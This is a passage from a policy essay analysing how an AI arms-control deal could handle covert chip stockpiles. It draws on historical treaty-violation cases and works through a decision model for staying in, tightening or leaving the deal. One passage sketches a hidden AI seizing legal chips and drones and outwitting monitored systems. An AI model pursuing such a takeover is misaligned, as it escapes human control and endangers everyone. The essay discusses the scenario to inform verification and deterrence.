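Recent data make the pace of progress look less comfortable than it did when the plan was published in July 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR in November, analysed figures that OpenAI had released for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, so lower is better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

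Better algorithms can lower the loss, but so can bigger training runs, which a covert project could not copy without millions of chips.

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump was mostly a one-off. In gw's account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and used the chips it had waiting. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the curve should flatten, and the episode mildly supports the view that compute is a key driver of progress. The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, which is too short to rule out a one-off jump.

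*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that a very large part of the speed-up in AI research comes from getting more out of each chip. This kind of progress is especially bad for an arms-control deal because it can raise the value of hidden chips as well as declared ones.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in December and warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. A covert project that kept a copy of a good pretrained model could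 therefore improve it substantially without repeating the most expensive training run.

Outsiders have trouble measuring any of this. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was withholding confidential details that might speed up its competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic evidently believes that some of its unpublished findings would help a rival. Plan A would make companies publish their training methods, so a covert project could expect to get useful information soon after the deal began.

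The 10 per cent estimate predates all of this. If gw's explanation is right, the estimate needs little change. If efficiency gains account for much of the acceleration, it is too low, because the project would start with better algorithms and gain more from later leaks. A modest increase seems reasonable, but not a sevenfold one, since a faster fall in one company's loss does not proportionally raise a hidden project's chance of success.

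### Why a later deal is riskier

The date of the deal is a greater concern in the paper. In its scenario, the deal begins about a year before the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading lab's entire programming staff. According to the paper, the risk from covert projects looks very manageable at that point and would look even more so if the deal came earlier. The risk would be much more worrying if the deal came after the automated coder, deep into the intelligence explosion.

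This is partly because less work would remain, and partly because AI would be doing much of it. A state that already has an automated coder can copy the trained model onto a few disks, which no chip census would find. It can then use its hidden chips for AI research from the first day, with each improvement speeding up the next. The toy model doesn't capture this well because it holds the gap in research speed constant, whereas a project that starts with a strong AI researcher may need few chips to keep improving.

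Forecasts for the automated coder moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median earlier from late 2029. In Plan A, the two governments' monitoring is not in place until 2030. If Kokotajlo's median is right and the deal keeps to that timetable, the automated coder will arrive before the monitoring does, and the reassuring version of the argument will no longer apply.

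Other models allow more time. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa simplifies the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to eight parameters and gets 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. On that forecast, a deal in 2030 would come with roughly two years of frontier work still to do. But Kwa also argues from Anthropic's coding figures that AI tools have plausibly more than doubled what the company's individual researchers can do. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A covert project would start with any of those breakthroughs made before the deal.

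### Hidden chips when the legal ones are gone

The value of a hidden stock also depends on how many chips everyone else has. The authors think that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because declared projects would be so much larger. They are less sure this would hold under a deal that destroys chip factories and most existing chips. One of them imagines such a world in 2040, where the economy has adjusted and talks about restarting AI have stalled. A covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is now a few years from fully automating AI research. Superintelligence could follow a few years later.

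The critic who proposed dismantling the industry is not persuaded, arguing that states that had blown up their own chipmaking machines would be serious about stopping AI. The critic thinks spies would have a more than 70 per cent chance of finding a covert project, and expects the other side to bomb it. The critic adds that fear of AI might stop either government from trying. Another participant objects that frightened governments would still be tempted to cheat, since each could gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the agreed limit. If both were very frightened, they might set a lower limit and then cheat on that. The critic replies that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating.

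The critic worries that a hidden AI would have more to take over under Plan A. If it were smarter than the declared AIs, it could plan how to move a few per cent of the legal chips to places that are hard to bomb, and then use the robots and drones that the legal economy had already built. Even 3 per cent of 200 million H100e is 6 million, twelve times the stock under the dam. In a world without big data centres or advanced robots, the same AI would have to build its own, and other countries would probably see the construction.

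A covert project would find it hard to seize the monitored chips. If it reached TED-AI, it would only have matched systems that the declared data centres had been running for years on far more chips. Its AI would have to become much more capable than those systems before it could expect to outwit them, and moving millions of monitored chips would expose the project. Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction is meant to deter such a seizure, but it would work only while the other side could still reach the chips. The danger is greatest if the hidden AI can improve itself quickly after passing the ceiling, because the other side would then have little time to respond.

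Plan A concedes that dismantling might be as good or better, and its modelling does not clearly favour either. Much depends on what happens to the hidden chips during a long halt. One commenter expects the stock to shrink as chips wear out, holders sell them, and insiders change their minds and talk. The commenter adds that governments would have to stop research into better chips, or a collapse of the deal would restart the race with much more compute than before. If a hidden stock of 100,000 working chips halved every five years from 2030, about 25,000 would still work in 2040. That would be trivial beside Plan A's declared data centres, but possibly a valuable head start if the other side had destroyed its own chips.

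## What have states done when they suspected cheating?

No government has yet had to respond to missing AI chips, but several have faced similar decisions over radars, missiles, nuclear material and poisons. In five of the best-known cases, the evidence ranged from clear satellite images to refugees' stories, and the accusers responded in very different ways. These cases can help show what an accuser gained or lost by waiting, but they are a poor guide to how often suspicion is justified, because they are famous partly for how well or badly they ended.

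### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. A nationwide defence needs large radars that take years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. In July 1983 American intelligence identified a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The CIA compared it with similar sites and estimated that the Soviets had been building it for two to two and a half years. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Moscow claimed that it was a space-tracking radar, which the treaty allowed anywhere.

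In a January 1984 report to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984), the Reagan administration found that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty. Officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* that a senior Pentagon official called such radars the foundation of any nationwide missile defence. Some intelligence analysts doubted that a fixed radar would be much use for one, because an enemy could easily attack it.

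Reagan stayed in the treaty and demanded that the Soviets take the radar down. In 1988 about twenty senators urged him to declare a "material breach", meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The declaration would have given the United States a legal basis for suspending the treaty. That July his national security adviser, Colin Powell, told him in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* that his advisers were split. Most thought there were sufficient grounds for the declaration, but no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Opponents feared that declaring a breach without acting on it would look weak. They also worried that Congress might respond by binding the country more tightly to the treaty, which would restrict Reagan's plans for missile defence.

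The administration also put pressure on Moscow by refusing to conclude any new strategic arms agreement until the Soviets dismantled the radar, a position it repeated in a December 1988 report (Reagan Library, 1988). At first this achieved little. At a treaty review in August 1988, the Soviets still attached unacceptable demands to any correction, according to an American statement on the Federation of American Scientists website (FAS, 1988).

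But the Soviets had already begun to make concessions. In September 1987 Moscow let members of Congress visit the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Mikhail Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted on dismantling the radar. Gorbachev agreed unconditionally in September 1989, and in October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated" the treaty. Dismantling had begun by May 1990, according to The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The two countries signed START, a treaty cutting their long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991.

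Soviet officials had known about the breach for years. In a December 1986 note held by the National Security Archive, the Central Committee official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. Another Soviet paper in the archive proposed, as a last resort, dismantling the equipment if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for ten years. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) also describes a 1986 CIA report that correctly explained the radar's purpose, which was to close a gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. The Soviets had chosen a site that broke the treaty because it saved money and was near transport.

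Washington was therefore right about the breach, but the officials who saw it as preparation for a nationwide defence were probably wrong. Waiting six years did the United States little harm because the Soviets never finished the radar. Gorbachev's rise to power also helped, which nobody could have counted on in 1983. The United States left the treaty anyway in 2002 because it wanted to build its own missile defences.

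### North Korea's plutonium and uranium

The first North Korean case began with the kind of accounting gap that a chip census might produce. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. IAEA inspectors analysed the plutonium and the waste, found that they did not match, and suspected three operations instead of one. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might have hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

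The inspectors asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. As the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* recounts, North Korea refused, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, its strongest form of access. North Korea refused again and announced in March that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it later suspended the withdrawal. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made.

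The United States considered bombing the reactor but chose to bargain. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and stopped building two larger ones, as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* explains. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and arranged the construction of two reactors of a different type. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but they never managed to verify the 1992 declaration. The United States accepted uncertainty about a small past stock to stop much larger future production.

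The second suspicion concerned uranium, which offers another route to a bomb. In the late 1990s the United States learned that North Korea was trying to buy equipment for enriching uranium. Arms Control Today's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* describes this early information as sketchy. By September 2002, however, American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was working towards production. American officials confronted North Korea in October and reported that it had admitted to the programme, but North Korea then denied this. The CIA warned in November that a plant could be making enough material for two or more bombs a year by mid-decade.

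North Korea indicated it wanted to negotiate, but the United States persuaded its partners to stop fuel oil shipments starting in December. North Korea lifted the freeze that month and ordered the inspectors out. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, restarted the reactor, and said it had extracted the plutonium from its stored fuel. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

By 2007 American intelligence agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea's enrichment effort was continuing. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern plant with 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010), he estimated that the plant could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if the operators reconfigured it. Outsiders had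 not detected the plant, although it was in the middle of a nuclear site they watched by satellite. Hecker had visited the same building in 2008, when it still contained equipment for making reactor fuel.

American officials had therefore been right about North Korea's ambitions, but they seem to have expected a working plant too early. Hecker and Carlin, in *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point With North Korea*, argue that the officials' larger mistake was to concentrate on uranium enrichment, which would take about a decade to become a real threat, when plutonium could produce a bomb within a few years. They estimate that in 2002 North Korea had no nuclear weapons and less than a few kilograms of plutonium, below the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. By 2010 Hecker put the stock at 24 to 42 kilograms.

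In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin blame successive American governments for making such decisions without comparing the technical risks of each option. Ending the deal did not stop North Korea's enrichment, and it ended the freeze on its plutonium, although North Korea was cheating and might have ended the freeze later anyway. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea may now have about 60 assembled warheads, according to the broadcaster DW.

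### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001, so when the United States later began to suspect that a new Russian missile broke the ban, it had to rely on its own intelligence.

Much of that evidence came from flight tests. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested at longer ranges from a fixed launcher. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

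The United States was slow to accuse Russia publicly. It noticed worrying activity as early as 2008, raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Even then it withheld most of the details. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) notes that American officials confirmed the missile's Russian name only in December 2017. Until then, Coats says, Russia denied that the missile existed while asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected it. Russia then admitted that it existed but denied that it could fly far enough to violate the treaty.

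Russia also accused the United States of violations, including launchers in Romania that it said could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the Americans would show that those launchers could not be converted. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia displayed the missile's canister anyway, but no one could determine the missile's range from the canister.

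The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and left in August. Two years earlier, Defense Secretary James Mattis had told senators that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though he thought letting it stand could undermine other arms agreements. By October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable". The Diplomat suspected the decision had more to do with John Bolton, the national security adviser, than with the missile. China was another reason, since it had many missiles in this range and had never joined the treaty.

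Leaving the INF Treaty freed the United States to build its own missiles, and it tested one within three weeks, but Russia did not give up the 9M729. Moscow announced a voluntary moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, then ended it in August 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). A Ukrainian official quoted in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) counted 23 launches against Ukraine between August and October. Ukrainian prosecutors said they had confirmed that one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to The Jerusalem Post. If they are right, the flight is strong evidence that the American accusation was correct.

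### Yellow rain

From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill and sometimes killed them. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence. A laboratory had found unusually high levels of fungal toxins in plant material from Cambodia. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies, in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

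That treaty provided for no inspectors. The United States published its evidence, pressed for a United Nations investigation and stayed in the convention. In its 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration called the use of toxins an established violation, which was firmer language than it used for the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Soviet Union denied the charge, and the United Nations experts could not reach a firm conclusion. Supporters of new American chemical weapons cited the charge when they campaigned for funding.

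Further investigation soon undermined the physical evidence. American and British military laboratories tested many more samples without finding the toxins. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen that bees had digested. Wild Asian honeybees sometimes leave the nest and defecate together in a shower of yellow droplets, and the researchers were caught in one in Thailand in 1984. When American officials interviewed refugees again, they could not corroborate the reported attacks. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and some researchers still think that chemical attacks of some kind took place.

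The Soviet Union was nevertheless breaking the convention on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility, and Meselson led the team that traced the deaths to a plume from the laboratory. A single finding in the 1984 report had covered both the secret weapons programme and the toxin attacks. It was right about the programme and probably wrong about the attacks, so discrediting the evidence for the attacks did not show that the Soviet Union was complying with the convention.

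### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors found a nuclear effort far more advanced than outsiders had realised, and Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for years. The inspectors left in 1998. By 2002 many intelligence agencies assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons again.

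They also cited another gap in Iraq's accounts as part of their case. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in the 1980s, but an Iraqi air force document showed 13,000. The missing 6,500 could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. American officials also pointed to aluminium tubes they thought were for centrifuges, documents about uranium from Niger, and an informant's account of mobile laboratories.

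Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, as well as separate nuclear inspections. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme and said the Niger documents were not authentic. Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, estimated that the remaining work would take months. The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March without waiting for it to be finished. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 4,000 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

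The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Troops found thousands of chemical shells and bombs, but these dated from before 1991. Iraq had destroyed so much without proper records or witnesses that it could not prove what it had done. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. Britain's Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting peaceful options.

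### What separated the cases

| Case | Could outsiders see the object? | How soon could it matter? | Did the accuser want to keep the deal? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | Years away | Mostly | Stayed and blocked new treaties |
| North Korean plutonium | No, but waste left traces | Soon | Yes | Bargained for a freeze |
| North Korean uranium | No | About a decade | Many officials did not | Stopped the fuel oil |
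| 9M729 | Tests, but not range once deployed | Already deployed by 2017 | At first | Left after five years of accusations |
| Yellow rain | Only disputed samples | Attacks supposedly under way | Yes | Accused and stayed |
| Iraq | There was no stockpile to see | No current threat | Wanted a new government | Invaded |

Because the Americans could see the radar, they could make a precise demand even though the Soviets were not honest about it. In September 1988 Nitze and Timbie wrote in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* that the transmitter antenna, the receiver antenna and the buildings that held them had to go, but that the power supply could perhaps stay. Moscow could meet that demand, and satellites could confirm that it had. Iraq was told to prove that it had no weapons, which it could not have done however well it behaved in 2003. An American request to inspect a particular Chinese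 dam would be more like the Krasnoyarsk demand, while a request to account for every missing chip would be more like the demand on Iraq.

A violation's military importance matters mainly because it affects how much time the other side has. The ABM Treaty restricted large radars because they were the slowest part of a missile defence to build, so a violation would leave the other side years to respond. The North Korean freeze controlled the faster route to a bomb more tightly than the slower one. Its critics wanted the opposite, but the freeze was still worth keeping. Waiting would carry as little risk as it did at Krasnoyarsk if a covert AI project needed a decade, but much more if it needed less than three years.

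Whether a government wants to keep a deal also affects how it reads the evidence. Arms Control Today quotes a former State Department official who thought some of his colleagues were determined to base their North Korea policy on worst-case assumptions about everything. Governments that already dislike a deal have a reason to treat an ambiguous violation as decisive, but proof of cheating is also a good reason to dislike a deal. Both effects probably shaped American policy on the INF Treaty.

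How much a state lost by leaving a deal depended on how much the deal still restrained the other side. By 2019 Russia had deployed its missile and the INF inspections had long since ended, so the United States lost less by leaving. In North Korea, the deal was still restricting the plutonium program, and inspectors were still on site. An AI deal with a small covert project would be more like the North Korean case. If China had 18 million H100e and had hidden 500,000 of them, ending the deal would free the other 17.5 million from inspection, about 35 times as many as the covert project was using.

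### Where the comparison with chips fails

The Krasnoyarsk radar was 30 storeys high and could not be moved, but chips are small and numerous. The project under the dam would need 62,500 servers, each holding eight H100s and weighing about 130 kilograms. Together they would weigh roughly 8,000 tonnes, or several hundred lorry loads spread over the year before the deal. An inspector who stopped one lorry would learn little about the others. Plutonium is even more compact and can sit in a vault without electricity, but chips are useless without power. A covert AI project might therefore be easier to detect after its chips were running than while they were arriving.

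Chips also lose value within years, because they wear out and newer ones outperform them. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so any plutonium that North Korea hid in 1992 would still be usable today. If the legal stock of chips grew tenfold over a decade while the hidden stock stayed at 500,000 H100e, the hidden share of the world's compute would fall from 0.25 to 0.025 per cent. States that suspect chip diversion therefore have more reason to be patient than states did in the nuclear cases, although better algorithms could make the old chips more dangerous in the meantime.

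The 9M729 is a weapon with no civilian use, but universities, hospitals and cloud companies all have reasons to own AI chips. Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison because it can also make fuel for power stations, which Hecker thought was the main purpose of the North Korean plant he saw. Even if inspectors found a hall of undeclared chips, Beijing could blame a company for failing to register it. The Soviets similarly claimed that their radar was for tracking objects in space, but its position and direction made that hard to believe. A chip's location reveals much less about its purpose, so inspectors would also need to know what it had been computing.

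A violation of an AI deal would also be harder to undo. Nitze and Timbie wanted the dismantling at Krasnoyarsk to restore the years of warning that the treaty had provided. Destroying a covert project's chips would stop its current work but would not erase hidden copies of its trained models or what its researchers had learned.

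## Should the suspicious party stay, tighten the deal or leave?

An American president who suspects a covert project but cannot prove it could leave the deal, carry on as before, or stay and demand stronger checks. The best choice depends on how likely cheating is, how much harm it would do, and how dangerous the world would be without the deal.

### The case for leaving

If China is cheating, it gains while the United States waits. American companies keep to the capability ceiling while China's covert project works towards passing it, partly by copying what those companies publish. If the United States left the deal, its companies could race again while they still had far more chips than China.

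Plan A would shrink that advantage. Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, gives the scenario's figures for each country's share of the world's AI compute. Before the deal, the United States has 80 per cent and China has 8 per cent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 per cent, which cuts the American lead from ten to one to less than two to one. China also catches up on algorithms, because companies everywhere have to publish theirs. A government that expects to leave the deal eventually therefore has a reason to leave early.

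Tolerance may also invite more cheating. If Washington notices that half a million chips are missing and does nothing, Beijing and every other government in the deal learn roughly how much they can divert without a response. Russia deployed the 9M729 missile in the years after Washington first complained about it, though a faster American response might not have prevented the deployment.

Both arguments are much weaker if China is honest, because the United States would then have ended a working deal over bad paperwork. Leaving also does nothing about any hidden chips and ends the inspections that might have found them.

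### The case for staying

On Plan A's assumptions, a covert project would need about a decade to become dangerous. But a collapse of the deal would restart work in the biggest data centres on both sides at once, with no agreed limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) lists human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse as the dangers of building superintelligence too early. Winning the race to build it would not protect the United States from extinction.

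Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who are very worried about covert projects should worry even more about an open race, because if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years on a tiny stock of chips, the leading companies could do it in a few months. In the toy model used earlier for covert projects, a 30-fold gap in compute makes the hidden project about 11 times slower, so two years of its work would take a leading lab roughly two months.

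This argument should persuade an official whose main fear is losing control of AI. An official who mainly fears Chinese domination could accept every step of it and still prefer a fast race that America would probably win to a slow race that America cannot observe. More evidence about missing chips would not settle their disagreement.

Staying in the deal would not be safe either. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A. Staying without changing anything would also do nothing to find the chips or discourage Beijing from hiding more.

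### The case for tightening

Tightening means keeping the deal but adding checks or restrictions, such as an inspection of the dam, a buyback or a cut in exempt military compute. Some of these would make it harder to add chips to the hidden stock, while others would reduce what the covert project could learn from legal research.

Tightening would also give the United States information that it would not get by waiting or leaving. If China opened the dam and inspectors found only turbines, American suspicion should fall sharply. If China refused, suspicion should rise, but by less, because an honest government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets.

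The drawback is that China would demand the same access in return. Repeated demands could also wear out an honest partner's patience, and a dishonest partner could spend months negotiating over an inspection while it moved the chips.

Plan A offers a government few intermediate steps. A critic of the AI Futures Project complains that it explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a dispute before doing so. The critic points to the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results than power alone would, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replies that his team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks that even letting governments muddle through, with the transparency Plan A provides, would be a significant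 improvement on the present. In the interview he mentions tariffs, extra controls and exclusion from the Olympics as ordinary ways to apply pressure.

Friedman would build the intermediate steps into the deal from the start, with limited inspections, reversible concessions, outside dispute resolution and withdrawal periods. A withdrawal period would be particularly useful. If the United States had to give six months' notice before leaving, China would have a last chance to open a suspicious site, and American officials would have time to reconsider. Both sides would also use those months to prepare for a race.

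### Detecting a breach in time

American arms control has long used a standard called effective verification, which helps explain when waiting is reasonable. The arms negotiator Paul Nitze gave its best-known definition in 1988, when he told senators considering the INF Treaty that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard does not require catching every breach. Secretary of State James Baker added in 1992 that verification should also detect patterns of minor violations, which partly answers the worry that tolerance invites more cheating.

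For a covert project, the standard comes down to a comparison of times:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the project becomes dangerous

In the toy model, a project with 500,000 H100e needs about 11 years to reach TED-AI, while one with 2.8 million needs about three. Suppose the United States would need a year to respond and has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding an undiscovered project. It then has ten years to find the smaller project, with a 65 per cent chance of success, but only two years to find the larger one, with a 19 per cent chance. If the annual chance were 30 per cent, these figures would rise to 97 and 51 per cent. The real gap between the two projects' chances of being found in time would probably be narrower, because a larger project is easier to find.

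The same deal could therefore meet Nitze's standard for the project under the dam and fail it for a diversion at the top of Plan A's range. A president deciding whether to wait another year should ask whether the United States could still respond if it found the project at the end of that year. For a 500,000-chip project that started in 2030, the answer in 2031 is probably yes.

Responding would be harder than it was in Nitze's time, when the United States could answer an illegal missile by building its own and both sides would be roughly as safe as before. If it answered a covert AI project by racing, it would be doing what the deal was meant to prevent.

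### A worked example

A simple model can bring these considerations together. The numbers are illustrative, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose that undetected Chinese cheating would cost the United States 100. This figure already allows for the chance that the covert project fails. Leaving the deal costs 40 whether or not China is cheating, and averts 90 per cent of the loss if it is. Tightening costs 2 and averts 30 per cent. If *p* is the probability that China is cheating, the expected losses are:

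- staying without changes: 100*p*
- tightening: 2 + 70*p*
- leaving: 40 + 10*p*

A government should tighten the deal if *p* is between about 7 and 63 per cent. It should do nothing if *p* is lower and leave if *p* is higher.

| Probability of cheating | Stay | Tighten | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 5.5 | 40.5 |
| 18% | 18.0 | 14.6 | 41.8 |
| 36% | 36.0 | 27.2 | 43.6 |
| 74% | 74.0 | 53.8 | 47.4 |

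The last two rows use the probabilities from the earlier example of a missing shipment. Officials who counted the report once put the probability at 36 per cent and should tighten the deal, while those who mistakenly counted it twice put it at 74 per cent and would leave. Because the true figure is 36 per cent, their mistake raises the expected loss from 27.2 to 43.6. Before leaving a deal, a president would do well to have someone check where each report originated.

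The threshold for leaving is sensitive to the other numbers as well.

| Change to the example | Leaving is the best choice above |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Undetected cheating costs 200 | 32% |
| Leaving costs 60 | 97% |
| Tightening averts nothing | 44% |
| Leaving averts only 60% of the loss | Never |

If leaving averts only 60 per cent of the loss from cheating, the United States loses 80 by leaving and 72 by tightening the deal, even when China is certainly cheating. Leaving could easily avert that little, because the covert project would keep its chips and China's declared data centres could start helping it openly. On the other hand, an official who thought cheating would be twice as harmful should leave at a 36 per cent probability of cheating, even without new evidence about whether it was happening.

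The model treats the decision as final, which understates the value of tightening. Tightening could include the search described earlier, which has a six-in-ten chance of finding a project if one exists. A president who starts at 36 per cent could tighten now and leave later if the search finds one. This lowers the expected loss from 27.2 to 22.9, provided that leaving later is as effective as leaving now.

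The benefit shrinks if leaving becomes less effective during the search. It disappears once leaving would avert less than 70 per cent of the loss, because the president would then do better to keep the tightened deal even after finding the project. Nitze's condition matters for the same reason, because discovering a violation is much less useful once it is too late to respond. The calculation also leaves out a better possible outcome, in which proof persuades China to shut the project down.

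### Dry tinder

The example assumes that leaving brings a loss of 40 whenever it happens. Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that a collapse would do more damage the later it came, because the deal holds back software from about 2030 while the world keeps building data centres. He compares the data centres to buildings of dry tinder, put up in a city after its people have stopped a fire just outside. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

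According to Davidson, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A collapse in 2033 would therefore lead to an explosion 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a collapse in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

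The 2040 figure is rough because Davidson uses the middle of the plan's range for compute growth from 2034 onwards, which is 0.1 to 0.3 powers of ten a year. The ends of that range give speed-ups of about 240 and 1,600.

Unused software would add to the danger. Governments would ban the published algorithms they thought too dangerous to use, but a country that broke the deal could start using them all almost at once. More companies and countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion, so each government would have more rivals to watch and be more tempted to move first.

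A fivefold speed-up from ten times the compute corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 in the toy model, the value that made the project under the dam take 11 years. The same assumption therefore makes hidden projects slow and a collapse fast. With an exponent of 0.5, the hidden project would need only about five years, but the compute added by 2040 would speed up an explosion by a factor of 100 instead of 600. A government that worries less about covert projects because compute is crucial therefore has to take the dry tinder of accumulated compute seriously.

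A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that anyone could squeeze a year of progress into a day. Some experiments take a week to give a result however many chips the researchers have. If even a tenth of the work could not be sped up, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about seven weeks in 2033 and five weeks in 2040. Those estimates seem more plausible than a single day, but five weeks is still very little time for two hostile governments to negotiate.

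*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the plan, replies differently, arguing that the danger may depend less on an explosion's speed than on how well people understand AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) when it starts. That understanding should improve each year the deal lasts. Davidson accepts that how much dry tinder matters depends on how dangerous the alternative is. If an explosion without the deal would almost certainly cause extinction, making it faster adds little risk. But if the alternative is slow progress with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, a very fast explosion could make things much worse.

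The extra compute would also let the United States respond faster to a covert project. If a year of frontier work took two weeks, American companies could overtake a hidden project soon after finding it, which would make Nitze's standard easier to meet. But this would require the kind of intelligence explosion that the deal forbids.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses dry tinder by making the new data centres easy to destroy. If the deal breaks down, each side destroys the data centres the other has built since the deal began, and both return to something like their earlier position. Kokotajlo recommends using two methods together.

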